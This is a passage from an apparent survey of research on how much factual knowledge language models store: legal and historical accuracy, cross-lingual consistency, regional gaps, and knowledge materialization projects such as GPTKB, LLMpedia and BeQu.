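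In the last row, GPT-4's share of wrong answers is smaller for lower courts only because it declined to answer more often. It declined to give a citation for 18% of the Supreme Court cases, 53% of the appeals cases and 73% of the district cases. Subtracting the refusals and the wrong answers leaves about 14% correct for the Supreme Court, 0.5% for the courts of appeals and 0.1% for the district courts.

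GPT-3.5 confirmed the existence of over 99% of the real Supreme Court cases but also 66% of the invented ones, so its confirmation did not prove that it knew a case.

Among the courts of appeals, error rates were lowest for the regions that include California, New York, Pennsylvania and Maine, and generally highest in the middle of the country. The D.C. Circuit was an exception, as the models did worst on it even though lawyers consider it perhaps the most influential of these courts. Dahl and colleagues also ranked Supreme Court cases by how central they are in the citation network. For three of the four models, errors fell sharply only around the top tenth. Errors were most common for the oldest and newest Supreme Court decisions and least common for those from 1953 to 1969.

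No database lists what each court decision established, so Dahl and colleagues tested questions about this by asking each model twice, with a setting that lets answers vary. If the two answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. GPT-4's answers about the central holding, the legal rule that later courts rely on, contradicted each other in 60 of 100 Supreme Court cases. The true error rate could be higher, because a model can give the same wrong answer twice.

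The legal results in the HalluHard table are more recent, but the rates of 34 to 46% without web search are not directly comparable with GPT-4's 58%. Fan and colleagues checked claims in long answers, and many of their questions concern general rules of law, such as whether a witness may testify that a defendant had spoken of leaving town. This may be why web search hardly changed GPT-5.2's result. Thinking made more difference, lowering GPT-5.2's rate from 46% to between 26% and 34%.

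### History: what past societies had

The Seshat Global History Databank records which features past societies had, from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution. Hauser, Kondor and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models' Expert-Level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, turned part of it into a multiple-choice test. It covers about 600 societies with 36,000 data points, backed by more than 2,700 scholarly references.

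Each question names a society, a period and a feature. For example, it might ask whether a certain kingdom had professional soldiers between two dates. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* lists four possible answers: present, inferred present, inferred absent and absent. "Inferred" describes the strength of the evidence, so a model can correctly answer that the kingdom had professional soldiers but still lose the point by choosing "present" instead of "inferred present".

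Hauser and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on each of the four answers. A model that always chose "present" would get 100% on that answer and 0% on the other three, which averages to 25% however common "present" was. The seven models scored from 33.6% (Llama-3.1-8B) to 46% (GPT-4-Turbo). Stanford AIMS Lab lists GPT-4-Turbo's ordinary accuracy as 53%, which suggests it did better on the more common answers.

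The more advanced models did worst on Oceania and sub-Saharan Africa. Scores were somewhat higher for the Americas, though the differences between regions were fairly small. Models did better on earlier periods, which is surprising because people have written far more about recent ones. This may be because models can often answer questions about early societies from the date alone, since no Neolithic village had gunpowder, for example.

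PsyPost's *AI models struggle with expert level global history knowledge* quotes one of the researchers, Maria del Rio-Chanona, who considered the models great for basic facts but not yet ready for PhD-level history. The researchers planned to test newer models. But in June 2026, the survey *Reasoning4Sciences* reported that nobody had yet systematically tested dedicated reasoning models, which generate reasoning steps before they answer, on historical tasks.

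The best recent evidence on history is indirect. In a side experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models such as GPT-5.2 short questions in five fields, including 50 about extremely obscure or invented historical facts. They found no clear difference between fields in how often the models made up answers. In art and research, where they separated the two kinds of question, models declined more often when the item was invented and answered wrongly more often when it was real but little known. Fifty questions are too few to estimate how much history a model has stored, and mixing real and invented facts makes this even harder.

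*Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (2026) compares five history tests and finds that scores drop sharply when the topics are global rather than Western, when the questions are open-ended rather than multiple-choice, and when models could not have seen the questions in training. The same models can therefore look like experts or beginners depending on the test.

### What a licensing exam leaves out

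The same contrast exists in law. GPT-4 passed the US bar exam in earlier research cited by Dahl and colleagues, but it gave false answers to more than half of their questions about cases. The two results are compatible because a bar exam mostly tests general rules and how to apply them. The question about the defendant who spoke of leaving town supplies all the facts of the case, and every textbook on evidence covers the rule needed to answer it. But few texts besides the decision itself mention who wrote a minor appeals court opinion.

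A model can score well on a field's exams while storing only a small share of its facts. Suppose a field has 1,000 general rules and a million details about particular cases. A model that has stored 950 of the rules and 50,000 of the details would get about 95% on an exam about the rules but would have stored only about 5% of the field's facts. Exam questions also often come with answer options, and a model may have seen many of the questions in training because preparation books repeat old ones with their answers.

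People don't know most of these details either. A doctor can pass every exam without knowing facts of the kind CTD contains, such as which proteins the pesticide dieldrin activates. A person's license is also evidence of years of training, including in how to look things up. A model's exam score is not evidence of such training, and it doesn't show how often the model will be right about facts that a doctor or lawyer would look up.

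### Why the facts are missing

We can't rank the three fields by how well models know them, because the tests use different questions and measures. AA-Omniscience's separate rankings for health and law don't allow that comparison either. However, the errors in each field seem to have different causes.

In law, the clearest cause of low scores is scarce text. US court decisions are public and models have trained on many of them, but few other documents discuss a typical district court decision, while thousands discuss a famous Supreme Court case. This is consistent with the sharp rise in accuracy for the most prominent cases, and with LexLM's results on Canadian law. In history, scarce text could also explain the low scores for Oceania and sub-Saharan Africa, but not the better results on early periods. CTD's facts about chemicals and proteins may also be rare in ordinary text, though neither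 medical test measured how often they occur.

Specialist vocabulary mattered most in the early medical tests. BioBERT and Bio-LM both learned from PubMed, but only Bio-LM had a vocabulary built from it. With hand-written prompts, Bio-LM averaged 5.7% correct and BioBERT 1.8%, though the two models differ in other ways too, so vocabulary may not explain the whole gap. The rise from 3% to 24% on MedLAMA shows how much knowledge had gone undetected because models had difficulty filling in long names. Today's chat models write such names routinely, so the problem came largely from the fill-in-the-blank format. The Seshat test avoids it by using multiple choice.

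Facts that change are a particular problem in law, because a later decision can overrule an earlier one while the old text stays in the training data. Dahl and colleagues asked GPT-4 when the Supreme Court had overruled each of 279 decisions, and it gave the wrong year for 73% of them. When they asked the same question about decisions that had never been overruled, GPT-4 accepted the false premise 53% of the time. Medical advice changes too, but Fan and colleagues used only guidelines published before 2023, so that the models could have seen them in training. Their results don't show whether a model would give the current recommendation or one that doctors have abandoned.

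## The same facts in other languages and about other countries

Most of the tests described so far are in English, so they don't measure whether a model that can produce a fact in English can also produce it in Arabic or Japanese. They also don't measure whether a model contains as many facts about Niger as about Norway. These are separate questions, since a model could give the same answers in every language and still contain few facts about Africa.

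### The first tests in many languages

*Multilingual LAMA* (Kassner, Dufter and Schütze, 2021) translated LAMA's T-REx and Google-RE facts into 53 languages. The resulting dataset, mLAMA, uses machine-translated templates and takes the names of people and places from Wikidata and a similar Google database. The paper tested mBERT, a version of BERT trained on the 104 largest Wikipedias, by having it choose among the answers that occur for each relation.

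On average, only 43% of the facts could be translated into a given language, so each language had a different set. mBERT's score in each language was therefore compared with its English score on the same facts. It ranged from about 20% to nearly 100% of the English score, and was below 60% in 32 of the 53 languages.

mBERT's guesses also changed with the language. To the question of where something was created, its most common answer was Italy in Italian, Germany in German, the Netherlands in Dutch and Japan in English. When the researchers took whichever answer the most languages gave, accuracy rose from 35% (in English alone) to 41%. Combining languages cancels out some of these biases, and it may also add facts that mBERT could not produce in English.

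*X-FACTR* (Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) covered 23 languages with hand-written prompts that follow each language's grammar, and allowed answers of several tokens. The models tested got less than 15% right even in English and Spanish, and less than 5% in languages such as Marathi and Yoruba. Accuracy was low partly because of the longer answers. mBERT's accuracy rose by three quarters on average when it was given the number of tokens in the answer.

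For half of the facts that mBERT got right in at least one language, it answered correctly in only one. For example, when asked who developed the chat program Tencent QQ, it answered "Tencent" in Chinese but "QQ" in English. Jiang and colleagues suggest that Chinese text mentions the company more often. However, both prompts contain the company's name, so mBERT may have copied it from the Chinese prompt.

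Models sometimes gave the right answer in the wrong language. Jiang and colleagues trained mBERT further on Wikipedia sentences after replacing some Greek names with English ones and vice versa. On Greek questions, it then got 9% right if only Greek answers counted, but 18% if English answers counted too. After further training without the swaps, the scores were 11% and 13%, respectively.

### Equal scores, different facts

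A model can have the same accuracy in two languages without knowing the same facts in both. Suppose it ranks three cities as the possible birthplace of two people:

| Person | Birthplace | Ranking in English | Ranking in Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dante | Florence | Florence, Rome, Milan | Rome, Florence, Milan |
| Marie Curie | Warsaw | Paris, Warsaw, Kraków | Warsaw, Paris, Kraków |

The model's accuracy is 50% in both English and Turkish, but it gets no fact right in both languages. If its Turkish rankings were the same as its English ones, its accuracy would still be 50% in each language, but its answers in the two languages would agree completely.

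Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, introduced a measure of this agreement called RankC. It compares the model's top choice in the two languages, then its top two, and so on through all *N* candidates. P@*j* is the share of the top *j* candidates that the two rankings have in common. The score for one question is

Σ *w*ⱼ × P@*j*, where *w*ⱼ = e^(*N* − *j*) / Σₖ e^(*N* − *k*)

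RankC is the average of these scores over all questions. With three candidates, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the top choice matters most. In the example, the top choices differ, but the top two and top three contain the same answers, which gives a RankC of about 0.33. Identical rankings score 1, even if every answer is wrong.

Qi and colleagues applied the measure to 6,792 questions in 17 languages, with about ten candidates per question. BLOOM with three billion parameters had the lowest average RankC, at 25%, not far above the about 16% that random rankings of ten candidates would get. This must be partly because BLOOM's developers left several of the 17 languages, including Dutch, Hungarian and Greek, out of its training text. But agreement was also fairly low in the other models. Between BLOOM's smallest and largest tested versions, accuracy rose from 21% to 26%, while RankC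 rose only about two points.

A model's answers in two languages agreed more when the languages shared more tokens. Across 53 languages, RankC correlated with shared vocabulary at 0.61 to 0.65, but with how closely the languages are related at only 0.28 to 0.40. Qi and colleagues conclude that facts may spread between languages mainly through shared tokens rather than through a representation of meaning common to all languages. For instance, BLOOM correctly gave London as David Cameron's workplace in Russian but answered Moscow in Ukrainian, where the question shared few tokens with the Russian one.

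### Facts documented in only one language

Well-known facts are a poor test of whether knowledge transfers between languages, because a model may have learned them separately in each. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, such as the German article on Tobias Meister, who dubs Brad Pitt into German. This fact probably appears many times in a model's German training data and seldom, if ever, in its Hindi data. The benchmark asks 384 questions in all 12 languages, and people checked the translations.

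Goldman and colleagues report two measures. Overall success is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in both the original language and the test language. Transfer is the share of the questions it gets right in the original language that it also gets right in the test language. Dividing overall success by transfer gives accuracy in the original language, shown in the first column below. All figures are percentages.

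| Model | Right in original language | Overall success | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 64 | 41.6 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 38.8 | 67.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57 | 34.4 | 60.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22 | 8.7 | 40.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12 | 2.8 | 23.5 |

About a third of the facts that Gemini 2.0 Pro gave correctly in their original language did not transfer to other languages. The true share is probably slightly larger, because the averages appear to include the original-language questions, which always count as transferred.

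Facts transferred more easily between languages with the same script. Gemini 2.0 Pro transferred all the facts it knew in German to Indonesian, but only 23.5% of those it knew in Portuguese to Japanese. Only 16 questions came from German, so the figure for any one pair is uncertain. But the pattern held across the languages written in the Latin alphabet, including Indonesian, which is unrelated to the European ones. Larger Qwen models improved mostly because they knew more facts in the original language. Above 14 billion parameters, a fivefold increase in size raised transfer by only about seven points.

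The researchers then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash hints. Its overall success rate rose from 34.5% to 41.4% when the prompt named the original language, and to 47.4% when it also gave the article's title, though a title such as "Tobias Meister" can give away the answer. With the article's text in the original language, the rate reached 94.3%. The model could evidently read a fact in one language and state it in another, so its main difficulty was recalling the fact.

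More recent models also read well across languages. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models an English Wikipedia article and its counterpart in another language, and only the counterpart contained the answer. GPT-5.5 and four other large models did about equally well whether the question was in English or the other language. Three models with eight billion parameters did 12 to 18 points worse when the question was in English. The facts were newer than the models' training data, so this test does not measure recall.

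*Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) found that recall still depended on script. After adjusting for question difficulty and how well each model read each language, it found no significant accuracy gap between languages that share a script, but accuracy was 13% lower between languages with different scripts.

### The same question about every country

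To compare countries, a test needs a fact that exists for all of them. Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, used 11 World Bank statistics, such as population, unemployment and maternal mortality, for about 200 countries. They put 2,225 questions in English to each of 20 models from 2023. For a model's answer *a* and the World Bank's figure *b*, the error is

|*a* − *b*| / max(*a*, *b*)

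If a country has ten million people and the model's answer is eight million, the error is 0.2. The average error was 0.316 for North America, 0.321 for Europe and Central Asia, and 0.461 for sub-Saharan Africa. The average rose from 0.346 for the richest group of countries to 0.480 for the poorest. The 15 countries with the lowest errors all had high incomes, and the 15 with the highest errors all had low incomes. Every model had a gap of at least 0.1 between its best and worst regions.

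Some of the gap may come from the statistics themselves. Nearly everyone in a rich country has electricity, so a model can answer 100% without knowing anything about the country. Carbon emissions per person, one of the statistics with the widest gaps, are tiny in many poor countries, so a small absolute error is a large relative one. However, Moayeri and colleagues excluded the 11% of replies from which they couldn't extract a number. If models declined to answer more often for poor countries, the real gap in knowledge is wider than the measured one.

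Web search nearly closed the income gap for a model from the company Cohere. The difference between the best and worst income groups fell from 0.15 to 0.02, and the average error fell from 0.416 to 0.231.

*TiEBe* (2025) also found large gaps between regions in every model it tested, using over 23,000 questions about notable events in 23 regions. *ListQA*, which asks for lists of facts, found in October 2026 that models of every family and size did worst on Africa and Asia. About 78% of its questions are about North America, so a model's overall score hardly reflects this weakness.

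### Separating the language from the subject

A model may wrongly answer a question in Arabic about an Arabic-speaking writer because of the question's language or because of its subject. Iferroudjene, Poggel and colleagues (2026), in *A Wikidata-Based Framework to Measure Cross-Lingual Bias in Multilingual Large Language Models*, built WILA-PopQA to separate these causes. It covers 2,079 people who have died, in nine groups of 231 based on the language they spoke or wrote. Because models store more facts about popular subjects, the researchers matched the groups by how many Wikipedia editions have an article on each person. They then asked 12 open models, with 7 to 16 billion parameters, about every person in all nine languages.

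The table shows what percentage of the variation in average scores came from the language of the question and what percentage from the language of the person.

| Fact | Question's language | Person's language |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 91.1 | 5.5 |
| Place of birth | 62.7 | 26.8 |
| Citizenship | 41.5 | 50.6 |
| Date of birth | 27.5 | 45.3 |

The question's language is the dominant factor for only two of the four facts, although Iferroudjene and colleagues call it the dominant factor. The figures for dates mean little, because the models got only 1% of the dates exactly right. For occupations, a program scored how similar each answer was to the reference. If the program is stricter in some languages, that would inflate the effect of the question's language.

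Prompt wording may matter as well. Every model scored best on birthplaces when questioned in Italian, whatever language the person in question spoke. The Italian prompt uses the word "paese" for the place of birth, which can mean either a town or a country, and naming the right country earns 0.8 points. Models may have scored well in Italian by naming the country.

Asking about people in their own language did not reliably help. Models scored lowest on Arabic questions for all four facts, and they answered questions about Arabic speakers much better in English or German. In ECLeKTic, models did best in the original language, but everyone in WILA-PopQA has articles in at least nine Wikipedias, so a model has probably read about them in English too. The local language is more likely to help when little has been written about the subject in other languages.

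Scores were also lowest for facts about Arabic speakers, even though the groups were equally popular by the researchers' measure. Someone asking in Arabic about an Arabic-speaking writer is therefore at a disadvantage because of both the language and the subject, at least with models of this size.

### Why models know less in some languages and about some places

The regional gaps most likely come from a shortage of text about some countries. The World Bank publishes the same statistics for nearly every country, so a model trained on its website would have seen the figures for Niger as well as Norway. But news reports and encyclopedias probably repeat the figures for rich countries far more often, and models learn facts through repetition. Moayeri and colleagues also suspect that the training data causes the gaps, but they did not test this. Neither a country's population nor the size of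 its economy predicted the error well.

*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) cites a study that followed a model through training. Whether the model learned a fact in a language depended mainly on how often the fact appeared in training text in that language. Transfer from other languages was the second most important influence and depended on script.

Differences in scripts and names seem to explain much of the loss between languages, though not the gaps in WorldBench, whose questions are all in English. A model that learned about a Serbian monastery from text in Cyrillic has to recognize the same monastery when its name appears in Latin letters. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* identifies difficulty matching names as one cause of the gap between languages. Training models to reason through the possible spellings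 before answering narrowed that gap significantly, which suggests that the models had already stored many of the facts they failed to recall.

It is harder to tell whether models store a fact once or separately for each language. *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) distinguishes facts that a model learns independently in each language, facts that are shared across languages, and facts that transfer from one language to another. A correct answer in two languages could come from any of the three. Qi and colleagues edited BLOOM's parameters so that its English output would name Microsoft as Steve Jobs's employer. The change carried over to Spanish and Vietnamese, but in Hungarian and Greek the model still ranked Apple higher. Since BLOOM had little or no training in those two languages, this is weak evidence for separate storage in general. The best models' transfer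 rates of 60 to 67% on ECLeKTic suggest that they store many facts in a form that works across several languages, though some of the facts may have appeared in other languages outside Wikipedia.

The reference data are also less complete for some regions and languages. Before matching for popularity, Iferroudjene and colleagues found 14,376 suitable English speakers in Wikidata but only 501 Hindi speakers. *Increasing Coverage and Precision of Textual Information in Multilingual Knowledge Graphs* (2023) found that Wikidata lacked many names in simplified Chinese. When a name is missing, test designers must drop the question or risk marking a correct answer wrong. Dropping these questions leaves mostly people and places that are famous worldwide, so the tests may miss many of the local facts on which models do worst.

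## GPTKB, LLMpedia and BeQu: asking a model to write down what it knows

All the tests described so far use questions that somebody chose, so they can't detect knowledge that nobody thought to ask about. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, call this availability bias, an idea from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who found that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A test built from Wikidata, for example, would have missed many of the facts that GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, produced about art periods and people's hobbies, because existing knowledge bases do not cover them.

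Another approach is to name a subject, have the model write down whatever facts it has stored about that subject, and check the result. Simon Razniewski's group at TU Dresden has done this in three projects. GPTKB collects triples, LLMpedia collects encyclopedia articles, and BeQu compares 20 models on the same subjects.

### From one entity to millions

Cohen and colleagues developed the basic method in 2023, using GPT-3. A program starts from one entity and asks the model which relations apply to it. It then asks for the objects of each relation separately, and the model may answer "don't know". The program repeats the process with each object that is an entity.

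This takes many requests per entity, so Hu and colleagues ask for all the triples at once. Their first subject was Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who imagined a system of linked documents in 1945. The model listed triples about him, including his affiliation with MIT and his birthplace in Everett, Massachusetts. The same model then picked out the objects that were named entities, and the program queried it about each one in turn. The program reached MIT in one step, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three. Picking out the entities was important because early versions of the program drifted into translations and other facts about language.

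The model writes each list without seeing the others, so the same thing often appears under several names. After the extraction, Hu and colleagues merged relations with similar names, such as "isA" and "instanceOf", which reduced 788,000 relations to 567,000. They also merged two entries for people if the entries had the same birth date, similar names and 30% of their triples in common. Many duplicates remained. The river Elbe, for example, has at least five entries, three of which give its length as 1,094 kilometres and two as 1,091.

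*GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) instead merges duplicates during extraction. Each entity has a short description. When a name comes up, the model receives the triple it came from and the descriptions of similar entities. This lets it distinguish Munich the city from *Munich* the film, and recognize "The Big Apple" as New York City. When people checked 100 cases in which the model had matched a new name to an existing entity, 91 were correct. *GPTKB Studio* (2026) is a tool for building such knowledge bases from any model and on any topic.

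### Size, cost and accuracy

*GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which came between these two versions, repeated the first extraction with GPT-4.1, a stronger model. The table compares all three versions, using the automated accuracy checks. A dash means the paper doesn't give the information.

| | First GPTKB | Version 1.5 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4.1 | – |
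| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38 million |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Cost of model calls | $3,500 | $14,136 | – |
| Duration | 27 hours | 18 days | – |
| Triples rated true | 31% | 75.5% | 92.8% |
| Triples rated plausible | 61% | 5% | 5.5% |
| Triples rated false | 7% | 19.5% | 0.5% |
| Entities found in Wikidata | 37% | 43% | 63% |

The share of true triples rises steeply, but the checks changed along with the models. For the first version, an LLM judge was given five short search results per triple and rated the triple "plausible" if the results were consistent with it but didn't confirm it. A similar check of version 1.5 rated far fewer triples plausible and 19.5% false. GPT-4.1 is unlikely to have written nearly three times as many false triples as the weaker GPT-4o mini, so the judge probably classified doubtful triples differently. When people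 checked 100 triples from version 1.5, they rated 75% true and 14% false.

For version 2.0, the judge was an AI agent that also saw a description of each subject. Without the descriptions, it rated only 80% of the triples true. Much of the improvement over version 1.5 may come from making clear which subject a triple is about when several share a name. People who checked 200 triples from version 2.0 rated 94.5% true.

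The first study includes a fairer comparison of models, with similar numbers of entities and the same kind of check for each. The judge confirmed 38% of the triples from GPT-4o mini, 69% from Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and 78% from GPT-4o.

Hu and colleagues put the cost of the first GPTKB at $0.0001 per correct triple and compare it with an earlier estimate of $2 to $6 per triple for hand-written knowledge bases. But the price of a hand-written triple includes checking that it is right, while GPTKB's users get all 101 million triples without knowing which third the judge would confirm.

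Most entities in the first GPTKB have no entry in Wikidata. Some are real but missing from Wikidata, and others are invented, such as the fictional character "Officer K.I.T.T. XV". Web searches confirmed that 74% of the entities exist. If that 74% includes every entity found in Wikidata, about 37% of all the entities are real but missing from it. The true share is probably lower, because the comparison relied on names and could miss entities that Wikidata lists under different ones. In a separate sample of 2,000 entities, Hu and colleagues found an exact match in Wikidata for only 24% and a similar name for another 6.5%.

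The entries also show which subjects a model writes about most. The first GPTKB has 281,000 entries classed as persons, 66,000 as films, 56,000 as companies and 46,000 as video games. It lists 119,000 people as American, 35,000 as British and 18,000 as French, but no more than 7,000 each as Chinese or Indian. Hu and colleagues suspect this is because the model's training text was mostly English. Starting from an American engineer probably isn't the reason. According to *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025) found that the choice of the first entity is inconsequential.

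### Why the totals don't count everything a model knows

Hu and colleagues stopped the first two extractions ten steps from Vannevar Bush, so neither run shows whether the process would end on its own. It might not, because a model could keep inventing new entities, such as a fifteenth and a sixteenth Officer K.I.T.T.

The prompt also affects the totals. It includes guidance that there may be 50 to 100 facts or more about a very popular subject, but only 5 or 10 about a less popular one. In the first GPTKB, the number of triples per entity clustered around 10 (860,000 entities) and 50 (66,000 entities), so GPT-4o mini seems to have treated the numbers in the prompt as targets. This may also be why GPT-4.1 produced no more triples in total than GPT-4o mini, even though it covered about twice as many entities.

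The lists also vary from one run to the next. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini about Vannevar Bush 100 times. In 52 runs it returned about 21 triples, and in 32 others about 38. The 52 shorter lists contained 79 different triples, each appearing in 14 lists on average. Some of these triples differ only in wording, so the count overstates how much the facts varied. Even so, a single run misses many facts that appear in others.

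The model also doesn't always give a fact in both directions. Of 318,000 triples in the first GPTKB that name someone's spouse, only 8,000 have a counterpart under the spouse's own entry. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that a model has to learn the two directions of a fact separately. However, a counterpart could also be missing because the model left the marriage out of one list or spelled a name differently.

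Hu and colleagues nevertheless use the total to estimate how densely a model stores facts. News reports put GPT-4o mini at about eight billion parameters, or 79 per triple. Lu and colleagues' estimate for Wikidata implies a similar figure, 67, but the similarity is probably a coincidence. OpenAI has not published the model's size, many of the triples are unconfirmed, and a different prompt or stopping point would have changed the total.

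### LLMpedia: a million articles from memory

People usually read a model's knowledge as prose, not triples, so in LLMpedia the model writes an outline and then a full article about each subject, with links to other subjects. A program removes links to general terms such as "engineer", merges duplicates such as "Deutschland" and "Germany", and adds the remaining subjects to the queue. GPT-5 mini wrote about a million articles this way. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and a model from DeepSeek wrote about 120,000 each. With some smaller collections on particular topics, the total is about 1.3 million. When the process stopped, the program had followed the links from only 16% of GPT-5 mini's subjects.

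All three models started from Vannevar Bush, but only 7.3% of the subjects they covered appear in all three collections. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that what models know is far more specific to each model than leaderboards suggest. They compared the first 120,000 subjects from each model and divided the 20,417 shared subjects by the 280,494 that appear in at least one collection. The shared subjects make up about 17% of each model's 120,000. A subject can also be missing because the model followed other links first and had not yet reached it. The low overlap therefore shows that the models associate subjects differently, not that a model knows nothing about the subjects it didn't reach.

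To check the articles, Saeed and Razniewski had GPT-4.1 nano extract up to ten claims from each and compare them with the Wikipedia article on the same subject. It rated each claim as supported, refuted or unverifiable, which means that the evidence didn't settle it. For subjects without a Wikipedia article, the judge used selected websites. A later paper, *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), presents the public website and reports these results for GPT-5 mini, in percent:

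| Articles | Supported | Refuted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step from Vannevar Bush | 94.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Three steps | 80.3 | 0.6 | 19.1 |
| Six steps | 56.0 | 1.0 | 43.0 |
| Random sample | 68.4 | 1.2 | 30.5 |
| Subjects not in Wikipedia | 57.6 | 0.6 | 41.8 |

The random sample covers only the 57% of subjects that have a Wikipedia article. The judge found usable web evidence for 72% of the others. Neither check covered the remaining subjects, about 12% of the total, which probably include any that GPT-5 mini made up.

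Three smaller collections suggest that topic matters more for weaker models. In Saeed and Razniewski's first set of results, precision is the share of verifiable claims that Wikipedia supports. GPT-5 mini's precision was about 94% on ancient Babylon, the US civil rights movement and Dutch colonization in Southeast Asia. Llama's was 81% on Babylon, 85% on civil rights and 78% on Dutch colonization.

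### Whether 68% is worse than an exam score

Saeed and Razniewski point out that 68.4% is more than 21 points below leading models' scores on MMLU, which are over 90%. They take this as a sign that fixed questions make models look more knowledgeable than they are. But the comparison counts every unverifiable claim as wrong. The share of claims that are true could be anywhere from 68.4%, if all the unverifiable ones are false, to almost 99%, if they are all true. MMLU's 90% falls within that range, so the comparison can't show whether GPT-5 mini is less accurate when it writes freely.

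At least some of the unverifiable claims are true. In GPT-5 mini's article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported four of the ten claims and left six undecided, but the selected websites supported five of those six. But models make more mistakes about obscure subjects, so unverifiable claims may well be false more often than claims that Wikipedia can settle.

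The very low share of refuted claims is uncertain too. An earlier audit of a smaller collection, reported in *LLMpedia*, rated 74.7% of the claims in a random sample as supported, 9.8% as refuted and 15.5% as unverifiable. The difference seems to come from the judging rather than the articles. Both audits list the same number of subjects three steps from Vannevar Bush, but the earlier one rated 7.0% of the claims in those articles as refuted and the later one 0.6%. The supported shares are closer, at 84.2% and 80.3%, so the later audit must have counted many claims as unverifiable that the earlier one had counted as refuted. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the main weakness of these articles is "silence, not error", but this depends heavily on how the judge separates unverifiable claims from refuted ones.

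Before the main run, Saeed and Razniewski tested the same settings on a small scale and found 89.5% of claims supported in a sample of 500 articles. This result was probably much better because the sample came from a run of only 5,000 articles. In the full collection, about 2,400 subjects lie within two steps of Vannevar Bush and another 41,000 lie three steps away, so a run of 5,000 would have ended by the third step. Over 90% of the full collection is at least four steps away, so the trial mostly measured how well GPT-5 mini writes about fairly prominent subjects. Its result is close to those of the earlier audit, which found 88.2% of claims supported at two steps and 84.2% at three.

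### BeQu: measuring what a model leaves out

The checks on GPTKB and LLMpedia cover what the models wrote, but not how much they left out. BeQu, the benchmark that *Beyond Questions* introduced, measures both. It has 10,000 subjects drawn at random from Wikipedia, excluding those with very short articles, few Wikidata statements or ambiguous names. For each subject, the researchers collected the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. A language model then extracted an average of about 110 reference triples per subject from the article and short excerpts of the web documents.

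The tested model receives GPTKB's prompt and lists triples. To measure precision, an LLM judge reads the ten most relevant passages from the collected texts and decides whether they support a triple. To measure coverage, the judge decides whether the model's triples together imply a reference triple.

Suppose the reference list for Dante has ten facts and a model writes six triples. If the passages support five of the six, its precision is 5/6, or 83%. If those triples imply three of the ten reference facts, its coverage is 3/10, or 30%. The model gets credit for five facts in one measure and three in the other because the passages also contain facts that are not on the list. BeQu ranks models by the harmonic mean of the two measures, called F1:

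F1 = 2 × 0.83 × 0.30 / (0.83 + 0.30) = 0.44

The researchers tested 20 models on 500 of the subjects in September and October 2026. They did not include the strongest models then available, such as Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows some of the results, and its first three columns are percentages.

| Model | Precision | Coverage | F1 | Triples per subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0 | 34.9 | 45.2 | 45 |
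| GPT-5.4 | 84.4 | 26.4 | 40.2 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 25.0 | 39.0 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 55.1 | 24.6 | 34.0 | 37 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.4 | 12.4 | 21.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 92.8 | 8.9 | 16.2 | 4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.6 | 5.6 | 9.3 | 16 |

No model covered more than 35% of the reference facts. Gemini 3 Flash covered the most by writing a lot, but about a third of what it wrote lacked support. GPT-5 Nano had the highest precision but wrote only about four triples per subject. Neither model is better for every purpose, and F1 doesn't show this difference because it combines precision and recall into one score.

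Larger models generally did better. Among the ten open models, F1 correlated at 0.81 with the logarithm of parameter count. Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters, was an exception, scoring below a Gemma model with 12 billion. It also did much worse than its size would predict on *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, which asks direct questions, so its low score here is probably not just due to short lists.

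The 35% is a share of BeQu's reference list, which doesn't cover everything people have written about a subject. When the researchers collected 200 web documents for some subjects, the first 20 contained only 41% of the information in the full set. The list also repeats facts in different words, as it must if Gemini 3.1 Pro's 13 triples per subject implied more than 20 reference triples. A model therefore gets more credit for a fact that many websites mention than for one that appears only once.

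### How far to trust the judge

BeQu's judge agreed with people on 80% of 200 decisions (84% for precision and 75% for coverage). To see which mistakes it tends to make, the researchers gave it the reference triples as if a model had written them. It accepted 91.5% of those from Wikipedia but only 64% of the full list, partly because the program had not found the right passages and partly because some of the web triples were poor. When the researchers replaced the objects of Wikipedia triples with wrong ones, the judge accepted only 2.2% of the altered triples.

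The judge therefore rarely accepts a false statement but often fails to confirm a true one. A model that reproduced the entire reference list would have a precision of about 64%, so the precision scores are probably too low, especially for models that go beyond Wikipedia.

The judge can also be too strict about coverage. One model described the Ramal de Braga in Portugal as a railway line and gave its connections, operator and length. It got no credit for the reference fact that the Ramal is a branch line, because none of its triples stated this. The same judge scored all the models, so large differences between them are still meaningful, though small ones often aren't. The researchers sort the 20 models into only nine groups that differ reliably.

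### Events and people
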